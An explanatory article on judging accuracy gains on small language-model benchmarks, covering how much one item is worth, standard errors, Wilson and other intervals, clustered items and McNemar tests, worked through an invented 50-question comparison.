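# Accuracy gains on small language benchmarks: item counts, data splits and statistical significance

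## What an accuracy score on a small benchmark measures

A language benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare language models. Some benchmarks have many thousands of questions, while others have a few hundred or as few as thirty. On a thirty-question test, one or two more correct answers can raise accuracy by several percentage points.

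The example used throughout is invented. Two models, A and B, answer the same 50 questions. A gets 41 right and B gets 39, so A scores 82% and B scores 78%. Both models are right on 36 of the questions and both are wrong on 6. Only A is right on 5, and only B is right on 3. The question is whether A's lead of two questions, or four percentage points, shows that it is the better model.

Published comparisons often assume the answer is yes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, described a "highest number is best" mentality, in which developers print the top score in bold and do not necessarily test whether chance could have produced it. By that convention, A's 82% goes in bold, but the two models would have tied at 40 correct answers if the benchmark's writers had replaced one of the five questions that only A answered correctly with another that only B could answer.

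### Items, sets and splits

An item is one test question, scored as right or wrong unless stated otherwise. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right.

Researchers who train a model themselves usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and measure the chosen version on the test set. A split is a division of the data into these sets, and the split ratio is the share each set receives. A seed is the number that fixes a random choice, such as which items land in which set, how a training run starts, or which answer a model samples. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives the working rule in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: "Anything goes on the training set", and the test set is for ranking.

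A benchmark's training, validation and test sets may differ from one another. WNLI is a small reading task in GLUE, a suite of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Each item has two possible answers, "follows" and "does not follow". The two are equally common in the training set, but 65% of the test items are "does not follow", so a program that always gave that answer would score 65%. Some sentences in the validation set also occur in the training set with the opposite answer, so a model that has memorised its training data gets them wrong.

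Many benchmarks for large language models have no training set, so every item is a test item. The developer has trained the model on a vast amount of text from elsewhere, and Hardt points out that outsiders cannot know or control whether that text included similar questions.

### What one item is worth

On a test of n items, each item is worth 100/n percentage points.

| Test set | Items | One item (points) | Two items (points) |
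|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Invented example | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| WNLI | 147 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.51 | 1.01 |

The AIME 2024 benchmark combines the two 15-question papers from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

A WNLI item starts from a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big". The model must decide whether a second sentence, "The trophy was too big", follows from the first. (Wang and colleagues count 146 test items. The figure of 147 comes from Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. One item is worth 0.68 points either way.)

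*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. The problems have an average of 7.7 unit tests each, which are small automatic checks run on the completed function.

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It includes only questions that expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly.

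For contrast, MMLU, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, has 14,042 items, and one of them is worth about 0.007 points.

Published percentages are easier to interpret as item counts. On 1 September 2026, the top four scores on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard were 95.45%, 95.20%, 94.70% and 94.44%. With 198 items, those are 189, 188.5, 187.5 and 187 correct answers. The halves probably arise because Vals AI asks the questions in two prompt styles and averages the results. First and fourth place are two items apart, and the top eleven models are within four and a half items of each other. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, meaning they are so close to the maximum that the test hardly distinguishes between strong models.

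Leads of this size have been reported before. Card and colleagues collected papers that claimed a new best result on GLUE tasks. On WNLI, the average improvement over the baseline was 1.72 points, or two and a half items.

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so accuracy on a single run can change only in steps of about 3.3 percentage points. A reported one-point gain must therefore come from averaging several runs.

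### Two meanings of "better"

"A is better than B" can mean that A answered more of the 50 items correctly than B did. If A answered 41 correctly and B answered 39, the claim is true in this sense, regardless of any statistical test.

It can also mean that A is better at questions of this kind. This second claim is about the population of questions, the larger set of similar questions that the 50 items are taken to represent. Miller calls this set a "super-population" and describes it as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. He assumes that the benchmark's items are drawn from it at random, which lets him study the skill behind the answers as well as the answers themselves. The 50 items are then like 50 voters in an opinion poll. A's lead on them is evidence about the rest of the population, but the strength of that evidence has to be calculated.

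The US standards agency has given the two quantities official names. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST's researchers tested 22 language models, and on GPQA Diamond they found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because it has to allow for the choice of questions. (Benchmark accuracy carries some uncertainty too, since a model may answer the same item differently on another run.)

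Sometimes only the first claim matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving-knowledge test whose questions are public. In New South Wales, for instance, learners can download the questions and answers from Service NSW's *Licence publications* page. A learner who has memorised them is ready for the test, no matter how they would do on other questions about road rules. Similarly, a firm that only needed a model to handle the same 50 standard queries every day could pick A, provided the answers stayed the same from day to day.

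Most people who read a benchmark score want to know which model is better in general, but a model can score higher on a particular set of questions without being better. Sida Wang describes two models that can answer only those test questions that leaked into their training data. Each of 100 questions had an even chance of leaking to each model, and by luck slightly more leaked to one of them. That model will score higher every time anyone repeats the test, but a fresh set of questions would show that it is no better than the other.

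A small lead can arise by chance even without a leak. In another of his examples, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false items right and a second gets 52, and each model always gives the same answer to the same item. On a new hundred items from the same population, the first model's count would typically rise or fall by about five, which is well over the second model's lead of two.

A lead on one benchmark can still be a good guide to a lead on another. Hardt reports that popular image-recognition models ranked in largely the same order across benchmarks, even though their scores differed. But those benchmarks had test sets of ten thousand pictures or more, so a visible gap between two models always reflected more than two items. Hardt also warns that rankings are not as stable on the multi-task benchmarks developers now use to compare language models.

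### When people pick the items

Almost none of the benchmarks in the table are random samples. People wrote the HumanEval problems by hand. WNLI is based on sentences that writers designed to defeat simple statistical methods. GPQA Diamond contains the questions left after filtering a larger set. No one had a list of all programming problems, or all hard science questions, to draw from.

The usual margin-of-error calculation works for HumanEval, but the result applies, at best, to other problems that the same people might have written in the same way, not to programming in general. Adding a thousand problems in the same style would make the estimate for that kind of problem very precise, but no more representative of programming in general.

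GLUE includes a diagnostic set of about 1,100 items that Wang and colleagues "hand-picked to address certain phenomena" such as double negation. They did not expect scores on this set to reflect overall performance, but they still thought it fair to compare models on it, and offered it as a tool for analysing errors.

Hand-made items also tend to come in related groups. To make WNLI, Wang and colleagues took each ambiguous sentence and replaced the pronoun with each noun it might refer to, so one sentence yields more than one item. A model that misreads the sentence may well get all of them wrong. The 147 items therefore provide less information than 147 unrelated questions would.

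Researchers can still treat hand-picked items as a sample, but they must say what the items are a sample of. For claims about anything broader, the calculated uncertainty is probably too small.

### Why benchmarks stay small

More questions would make a small benchmark more precise, but writing them is expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe that the large, older benchmarks mostly contain fairly simple tasks that many models have already mastered. Newer benchmarks test specialised or advanced work, need experts to write and mark them, and often have only tens to hundreds of items per task.

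CUAD is a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. FrontierMath has around 300 problems and took more than 60 expert mathematicians to produce. MLE Bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, and LiveBench averages 55 items per task.

Free questions from the internet are a poor substitute for new ones, because models have often trained on the answers. The HumanEval problems had to be new because the models under test had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, the code-sharing site. More than ten public repositories there held solutions to problems from a single contest site, Codeforces.

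New tests also stop being useful quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year. John Pavlus describes new benchmarks appearing and falling "with clockwork regularity" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Paying experts for thousands of questions is hard to justify when the questions may be useful for less than a year.

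A large benchmark can still have very few problems in some categories. Some of FrontierMath's 23 categories contain fewer than three, so comparing models within one of them means comparing only one or two answers from each model.

### The p-value and the 95% interval

Two statistical terms come up whenever someone asks whether a lead on a test is more than luck.

Even if A and B were equally good over the whole population of questions, one of them would lead on most sets of 50 by chance. The p-value is the probability, assuming they are equally good, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. If it is small, equal ability is a poor explanation of the lead. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, or one in twenty. The p-value for A's two-item lead, calculated later, depends on the eight items where exactly one model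 was right.

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the models are equally good, so a value of 0.05 does not mean there is a 5% chance that they are.

A 95% interval is a range around a measured value, such as A's 82% or the four-point gap between A and B. If a hundred teams each drew their own 50 items from the same population, tested A on them and computed an interval by the same method, about 95 of the intervals would contain A's true accuracy over that population, provided the method works as intended. A team could not tell from its own result whether its interval was one of the five or so that missed.

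A 95% Bayesian interval is a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy. To calculate one, the analyst must state beforehand how plausible each possible accuracy is. Bowyer and colleagues note that readers often mistakenly interpret confidence intervals the same way.

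## How uncertain a single accuracy score is

Model A got 41 of the 50 items right. On a different 50 items from the same population, it might have got 38 or 44 right without being any better or worse. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For items scored right or wrong, it depends only on the accuracy and the number of items.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Let p be a model's true accuracy, meaning the share of the whole population of questions that it would answer correctly. Pick one question at random and score the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is p. A right answer is 1 − p above that average and a wrong answer is p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

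p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If the items are independent, their variances add up, so the number of right answers on n items has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Since p is unknown, in practice we use the measured accuracy instead. A's standard error is then √(0.82 × 0.18 / 50) = 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points, and B's is 5.9 points. A's standard error is equivalent to 2.7 items, so a new set of questions would typically change A's score by more than its two-item lead over B.

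The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. At 82% accuracy, the standard error is 5.4 points with 50 items, 2.7 with 200 and 1.4 with 800. Reducing it to one point would take nearly 1,500 items.

| Test set | Items | Standard error at 50% accuracy (points) | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
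| Invented example | 50 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| WNLI | 146 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, but it is not negligible even for high scores. A score of 189 out of 198 on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is larger than the one-point gap between first and fourth place on the September 2026 leaderboard.

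The formula is wrong for benchmarks that give partial credit. For these, Miller calculates the variance by squaring each item score's distance from the mean, adding up the squares and dividing by n − 1. He then divides the variance by n and takes the square root to get the standard error. He points out that Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on partial-credit scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

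### The usual interval and where it fails

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the Central Limit Theorem, under which the average of independent draws gets closer to following a bell-shaped normal curve as the number of draws grows. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. For A, this "normal interval" runs from 71.4% to 92.6%.

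If a model gets all 50 items right, the formula gives √(1 × 0 / 50) = 0, so the interval contains only 100%. That would mean the model never makes a mistake on questions of this kind, which 50 right answers cannot establish.

The interval can also extend above 100% when a score is nearly perfect. With 48 right out of 50, it runs from 90.6% to 101.4%. Bowyer and colleagues show that this happens when the share of wrong answers is below 1/(1 + n/1.96²), where n is the number of items. On any test of 15 items or more, that means one, two or three mistakes.

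Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for real results on two small tests. One, by the software company LangChain, has 20 questions and requires a model to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. The other is the second AIME paper of 2025, which has 15 questions. On both tests, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range of scores.

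Calculating the standard error from the measured score can make a lucky score look more precise than it is. This is more serious than an impossible limit, which is easy to spot, because it can't be detected from a single result. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 82%, but on a lucky set of questions it gets 46 out of 50, or 92%. The standard error calculated from that score is 3.8 points, compared with 5.4 points if calculated from the true accuracy. The resulting interval is 84.5% to 99.5%, which excludes the true accuracy.

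### The Wilson interval

In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson published an interval that avoids this. It contains every true accuracy θ that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, with the standard error calculated from θ and not from the score. For A, which scored 82% on 50 items, the interval runs from 69.2% to 90.2%. At θ = 69.2% the standard error is 6.5 points, and adding 1.96 times that, or 12.8 points, gives 82%. At θ = 90.2% the standard error is 4.2 points, and subtracting 1.96 times that also gives 82%.

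Finding the ends in general means solving a quadratic equation in θ. Writing p for the measured accuracy and z for 1.96, the solution is

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)

For A, z²/n is 3.84/50, or 0.077. The centre is (0.82 + 0.038)/1.077 = 0.797 and the half-width is 0.105, so the interval runs from 69.2% to 90.2%. For B, the centre is 0.760 and the half-width is 0.112, so its interval runs from 64.8% to 87.2%.

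The centre of the Wilson interval is lower than the measured score in both cases. It equals the accuracy the model would have with 3.84 extra items, half of them right and half wrong: (41 + 1.92)/(50 + 3.84) = 0.797. On 50 items this moves the estimate about two points towards 50%. On MMLU the shift is less than a hundredth of a point. The lucky model with 46 right gets a Wilson interval of 81.2% to 96.8%, which does contain its true accuracy of 82%.

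### Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

Wilson's method still uses the normal curve. The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probability of each possible number of right answers. For A, its lower end is 68.6%, the true accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 41 or more right. Its upper end is 91.4%, the accuracy at which the chance of getting 41 or fewer right is 2.5%.

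This method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy is, where coverage means the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. Because scores move in whole items, no method can have exactly 95% coverage at every accuracy. A method that never falls below 95% must therefore be above it most of the time, which makes its intervals wider than they need to be.

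The simplest prior, or starting assumption, for a Bayesian interval is uniform, meaning that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After 41 right answers and 9 wrong ones, the plausibility of a true accuracy θ is proportional to θ⁴¹(1 − θ)⁹. This is a Beta distribution with parameters 42 and 10, one more than each count. Cutting off 2.5% of the area under the curve at each end leaves a 95% interval of 69.1% to 90.2%.

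| Method | A, 41 of 50 | B, 39 of 50 | A perfect 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.4–92.6% | 66.5–89.5% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 69.2–90.2% | 64.8–87.2% | 92.9–100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 68.6–91.4% | 64.0–88.5% | 92.9–100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.1–90.2% | 64.7–87.2% | 93.0–99.95% |

All four methods give A an interval between 21 and 23 points wide. A's interval overlaps most of B's, but the overlap does not show which model is better, because both answered the same items. For a score like 41 out of 50, the choice of method matters far less than the width of the interval. The methods differ more near a perfect score, where leading models now often are.

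### Why the bootstrap does not help

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw 50 items at random from the 50 they have, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the accuracy on this new set, repeat the process thousands of times and keep the middle 95% of the results. Miller cites OpenAI's evaluation software as an example.

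The bootstrap can also understate uncertainty on small samples. It doesn't assume a normal curve, but it only resamples the answers the model already gave. If a model got all 50 items right, every resample also scores 100%, and the interval again has zero width. If it got 49 right, the bootstrap interval is about 94% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 89.5% to 99.6%.

The spread of the reshuffled accuracies is √(p(1 − p)/n) with the measured score in place of p, the same quantity the normal interval uses. Sida Wang shows algebraically that, for comparisons between two models, the bootstrap and the direct calculation give the same variance. He offers this as a check on his method. It is a good check for large sets but less reassuring for small ones, because both calculations use the same few answers.

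### How often the intervals are right

A simulation can check whether an interval contains the true accuracy, because whoever runs it sets that accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random from 0 to 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 simulated tests in total. They computed intervals by each method at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and measured coverage, which is how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. When they ran the experiment five times with different random seeds, coverage varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

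On small sets, the coverage of the normal and bootstrap intervals fell well below the stated levels. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. They were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated levels at all four sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

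Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a separate set of simulations. One part used twelve fixed true accuracies between 2% and 98%. The other used real results, drawing small random subsets from larger benchmarks and treating a model's accuracy on the full benchmark as its true accuracy. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Items | Normal, simulated | Bootstrap, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Normal, real | Bootstrap, real | Wilson, real |
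|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

The simulated figures look worse than the real ones because seven of the twelve accuracies were within ten points of 0 or 100%, where the normal interval performs worst. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 36% chance of getting 50 out of 50. When it does, the normal interval shrinks to the single point 100% and excludes the true accuracy. In the worst combination of accuracy and test size that Arawjo tried, the normal interval contained the true accuracy 17% of the time. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 91%.

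A common adjustment replaces 1.96 with the slightly larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which is 2.01 for 50 items. In Arawjo's simulations, this raised coverage at 50 items only from 87.5% to 87.8%, so the multiplier was not the main cause of the low coverage.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores and advises against bootstrap intervals on fewer than 100 items. The accompanying software reports no statistics for tests of fewer than 15 items.

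### How many items are enough for the normal interval?

Miller recommends the normal interval, arguing that the Central Limit Theorem applies to any evaluation with "a large number of questions". He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. He gives no figure for "large", though one of his worked examples is HumanEval, which has 164 items. Sida Wang accepts the normal approximation above about 100 items.

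Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal interval works when its assumptions hold, but they argue that whether a given n is large enough depends on the case and is hard to know in advance. They kept the phrase "a few hundred" in their title vague on purpose, so that nobody would read it as a cutoff below which the interval is always invalid and above which it is always sound. They see little reason to risk using the normal interval when other methods are just as easy to run and do no worse on large sets.

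Arawjo's figures help explain the disagreement. With 100 items, the normal interval had 94.9% coverage on real benchmark results, as expected from Sida Wang's rule, but 91.3% on the simulated accuracies, many of which were extreme. The number of items is therefore a poor guide by itself. A test with 198 items is well over the threshold of 100, but for a model that makes 9 errors on it, the normal interval is 92.6% to 98.4% and the Wilson interval is 91.6% to 97.6%. The shift is about a point, as large as the gap between first and fourth place on the leaderboard. For a model that scores 60% on the same test, the shift would be about a fifth of a point.

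A common objection to the Bayesian alternative is that its interval depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues reply that they chose a uniform prior so that the benchmark results, rather than expectations about the model, would determine the interval. A more informative prior could give a narrower interval, but choosing one well requires reliable information about the model's accuracy beforehand.

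Their main simulation also somewhat favoured the Bayesian method. They drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, and when the two match, average coverage is correct by construction. They then repeated the test with true accuracies concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on the smallest sets, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of items grew. The Wilson interval needs no prior and performs about as well, so it is the simpler choice for a single accuracy score on items marked right or wrong.

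### When items come in groups

Every interval so far assumes that the items are independent. Reading tests often break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, a group that statisticians call a cluster. WNLI items that come from the same ambiguous sentence also form a cluster, as do repeated answers to one question if each counts as a separate item.

At one extreme, a model gets either every question in a cluster right or every question wrong. Each cluster then provides as much information as one item. At the other extreme, success on one question says nothing about the others, and the ordinary formula is correct. Most tests are somewhere in between, and Miller uses a formula from the social sciences to estimate where:

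clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items, and s̄ is the model's average score. The sum counts every pair of items in the same cluster twice. For A, whose average is 0.82, two right answers in a cluster contribute 0.18 × 0.18, or 0.03, and two wrong answers contribute 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67. A right answer and a wrong one contribute −0.15. These contributions roughly cancel out if right and wrong answers are scattered at random among the clusters, but if the errors bunch together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

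Suppose A's 50 items were five questions on each of ten passages, and its nine errors were all five questions on one passage and four of the five on another. The sum is then 25.5, and dividing by 50² gives 0.0102. Adding the ordinary SE², 0.0030, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 11.5 points, up from 5.4. The score is still 41 out of 50, but it is a much less precise estimate of A's accuracy on new passages.

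Miller measured the effect on three real benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and the ten versions of a problem form a cluster. The last column gives the number of independent items that would have the same standard error. This is calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

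| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with just over three for RACE-H. MGSM translates 250 problems into ten languages, and the resulting 2,500 items give a score about as precise as 710 independent items would. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow for reading tests. Sida Wang says that correcting for related questions could matter a good deal and that he has not yet included this correction in his own measurements.

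On small tests the clustered formula has the same weakness as the ordinary one, because it also relies on the normal curve and estimates the spread from the data. In the invented case above, it estimates that spread from only ten passages. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests in which a model's accuracy varied from one group of questions to the next. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval had the right coverage on small sets. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals don't solve this problem, because both assume independent items.

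Only one method, a Bayesian interval that accounts for the clusters, achieved the right coverage at every size. It starts with 10,000 random guesses, each with an overall accuracy and a figure for how much accuracy varies between clusters. It weights each guess by how probable the observed results would be if that guess were true, then redraws 10,000 accuracies from the guesses in proportion to those weights. The interval is the middle 95% of the redrawn accuracies. Bowyer and colleagues first tested the method on data that fitted its assumptions, but its coverage stayed close to the stated level when they drew the true accuracies from other distributions.

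## Testing a difference between two models on the same items

Each interval, 69.2% to 90.2% for A and 64.8% to 87.2% for B, describes one model on its own. But A and B answered the same 50 questions, so we can also compare their answers item by item.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| A wrong | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 39 | 11 | 50 |

A's lead is (36 + 5) − (36 + 3) = 2. The 36 items that both models got right cancel out, and the 6 that both got wrong add nothing to either total. The lead therefore depends only on the 8 items that exactly one model got right, which statisticians call discordant items. If A alone is right on b items and B alone is right on c, A's lead is b − c.

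Adding a thousand questions so easy that both models got all of them right would shrink the gap from 4 points to 0.2, but the evidence about which model is better would still be five items against three.

### A coin toss for each discordant item

If A and B are equally good over the whole population of questions, questions that only A can answer are as common as questions that only B can answer. A discordant item is therefore equally likely to go to either model. The p-value is the chance that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed results, in either direction.

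The eight tosses in the example have 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. Five heads occur in 56 of them, six in 28, seven in 8 and eight in 1, which makes 93 sequences with five or more heads. Another 93 have five or more tails, so the p-value is 186/256, or 0.73. Two equally good models that disagreed on eight items would differ by at least two correct answers nearly three-quarters of the time.

This is the exact McNemar test, a form of the sign test. It is named after Quinn McNemar, who published a test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, runs it with one Python command, `binomtest(b, b+c, 0.5)`. The command does not need the total number of items, because a 5–3 split gives a p-value of 0.73 whether the benchmark has 50 items or 5,000.

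### The smallest lead that can be significant

When two models differ by one item, the number of discordant items (those only one model got right) is odd, as in 1–0, 2–1 or 121–120. The exact test treats each discordant item as a fair coin toss. An odd number of tosses can't end in a tie, so one side always leads by at least one, and the p-value is exactly 1 on a benchmark of any size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a real example from Winogrande, a 1,267-item test of ambiguous pronouns. Mistral-7B-Instruct alone was right on 121 items and Llama-3-8B alone on 120, and the exact p-value was 1.000.

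A two-item lead requires an even number of discordant items, n. With an even number of tosses, the only result that doesn't put one side at least two ahead is a tie, so

p-value = 1 − (chance of a tie) = 1 − C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, n/2) is the number of sequences with equal heads and tails. With two tosses the chance of a tie is one half, so a 2–0 split has a p-value of 0.5. Each further pair of tosses multiplies the chance of a tie by (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is less than 1. Ties become rarer and the p-value rises: 0.63 for 3–1, 0.69 for 4–2, 0.73 for 5–3. It never falls below 0.5.

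For a larger lead of d items, the p-value is lowest when the trailing model wins no items. It is then the probability that all d tosses land the same way, 2 × (1/2)ᵈ, which is 0.25 for a lead of three items, 0.125 for four, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six.

A given lead is weaker evidence when both models win some items than when one model wins them all. If each model wins one more item, the lead d stays the same, but there are two more coin tosses. These raise a quarter of the sequences with a lead of d − 2 to d and lower a quarter of those with a lead of d below it. Sequences with a lead of d − 2 are more common because they are closer to an even split, so the chance of a lead of at least d goes up. Six items is therefore the smallest lead that can have a p-value below 0.05, and only if the other model wins none. At 7–1 the lead is also six, but the p-value is 0.070.

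| A alone – B alone | Lead | Exact p-value | Mid-p | Chi-squared, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2–0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 5–3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 6–4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 4–0 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5–0 | 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6–0 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 7–1 | 6 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 8–1 | 7 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

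(The last two columns are for variants of the test described below.)

The lead required for significance grows with the number of items that only the other model answers correctly. In the example, only B is correct on three items, so A would need twelve that only it answers correctly, a lead of nine items or 18 percentage points.

The result is also useful when a developer publishes only total scores. If A got 41 of 50 and B got 39, the split could be anywhere from 2–0 to 11–9. The p-value would be between 0.50 and 0.82 in every case, so the lead could not be significant.

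Testing a larger lead does require the item-by-item results. Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, trained language models further on Arabic texts and compared each with its original version on 150 Egyptian idioms. In one run Qwen3-8B had a net gain of seven items, with a p-value of 0.016. A seven-item gain gives that value only if the further-trained model still got right every item the original had. In another run Llama-3.1-8B had a net gain of twelve items, but this larger gain was not significant. That is possible only if the further-trained model got wrong at least ten items the original had got right, and got right at least 22 that the original had got wrong.

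*PriorProof* (2026) has a similar case. Of 76 test pairs, a language model was right on 15 that a rival automatic method got wrong, and wrong on 8 that the rival got right. The model's lead of seven items, or nine percentage points, had a p-value of 0.21.

### Chi-squared and mid-p versions

Before computers, adding up coin-toss probabilities was slow, and McNemar's formula replaced the sum with a smooth curve:

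χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The p-value comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a number drawn from a standard normal curve. This approximation is accurate only when there are many discordant items. For a 4–0 split, the formula gives 16/4 = 4 and a p-value of 0.046, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. But four fair coin tosses land all heads or all tails in 2 of 16 possible sequences, so the exact p-value is 0.125.

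*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) counted how often Opus 5 rejected flawed engineering problems under two test conditions. On 20 problems about beams, it rejected 60% under the first condition and 40% under the second. The whole difference came from four problems, which it rejected only under the first condition. The paper used the exact test and reported a p-value of 0.12. Under the uncorrected formula, the same difference would have been significant.

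A common fix, the continuity correction, subtracts 1 from the lead before squaring it. The 4–0 split then has a p-value of 0.13. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this correction. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that runs the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items and the corrected formula otherwise. The choice of test can also matter on large benchmarks if the result is close to the threshold. Kotawala compared two models on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. The discordant items split 295 to 249, which gives a p-value of 0.049 by the uncorrected formula and 0.054 by the exact test.

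Some statisticians think the exact test is too strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version would wrongly find a difference at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. An ideal test would be wrong 5% of the time. The exact test averaged 2.0%, and only 0.9% with 30 pairs or fewer. The uncorrected formula averaged 4.3%, exceeding 5% in 29% of the scenarios but never going above 5.4%.

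Fagerland and colleagues advise against both the exact test and the continuity correction "in any situation". They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For a 7–1 split, this gives 0.070 − 0.031 = 0.039. The mid-p test's error rate averaged 3.5% and did not exceed 5% in any scenario.

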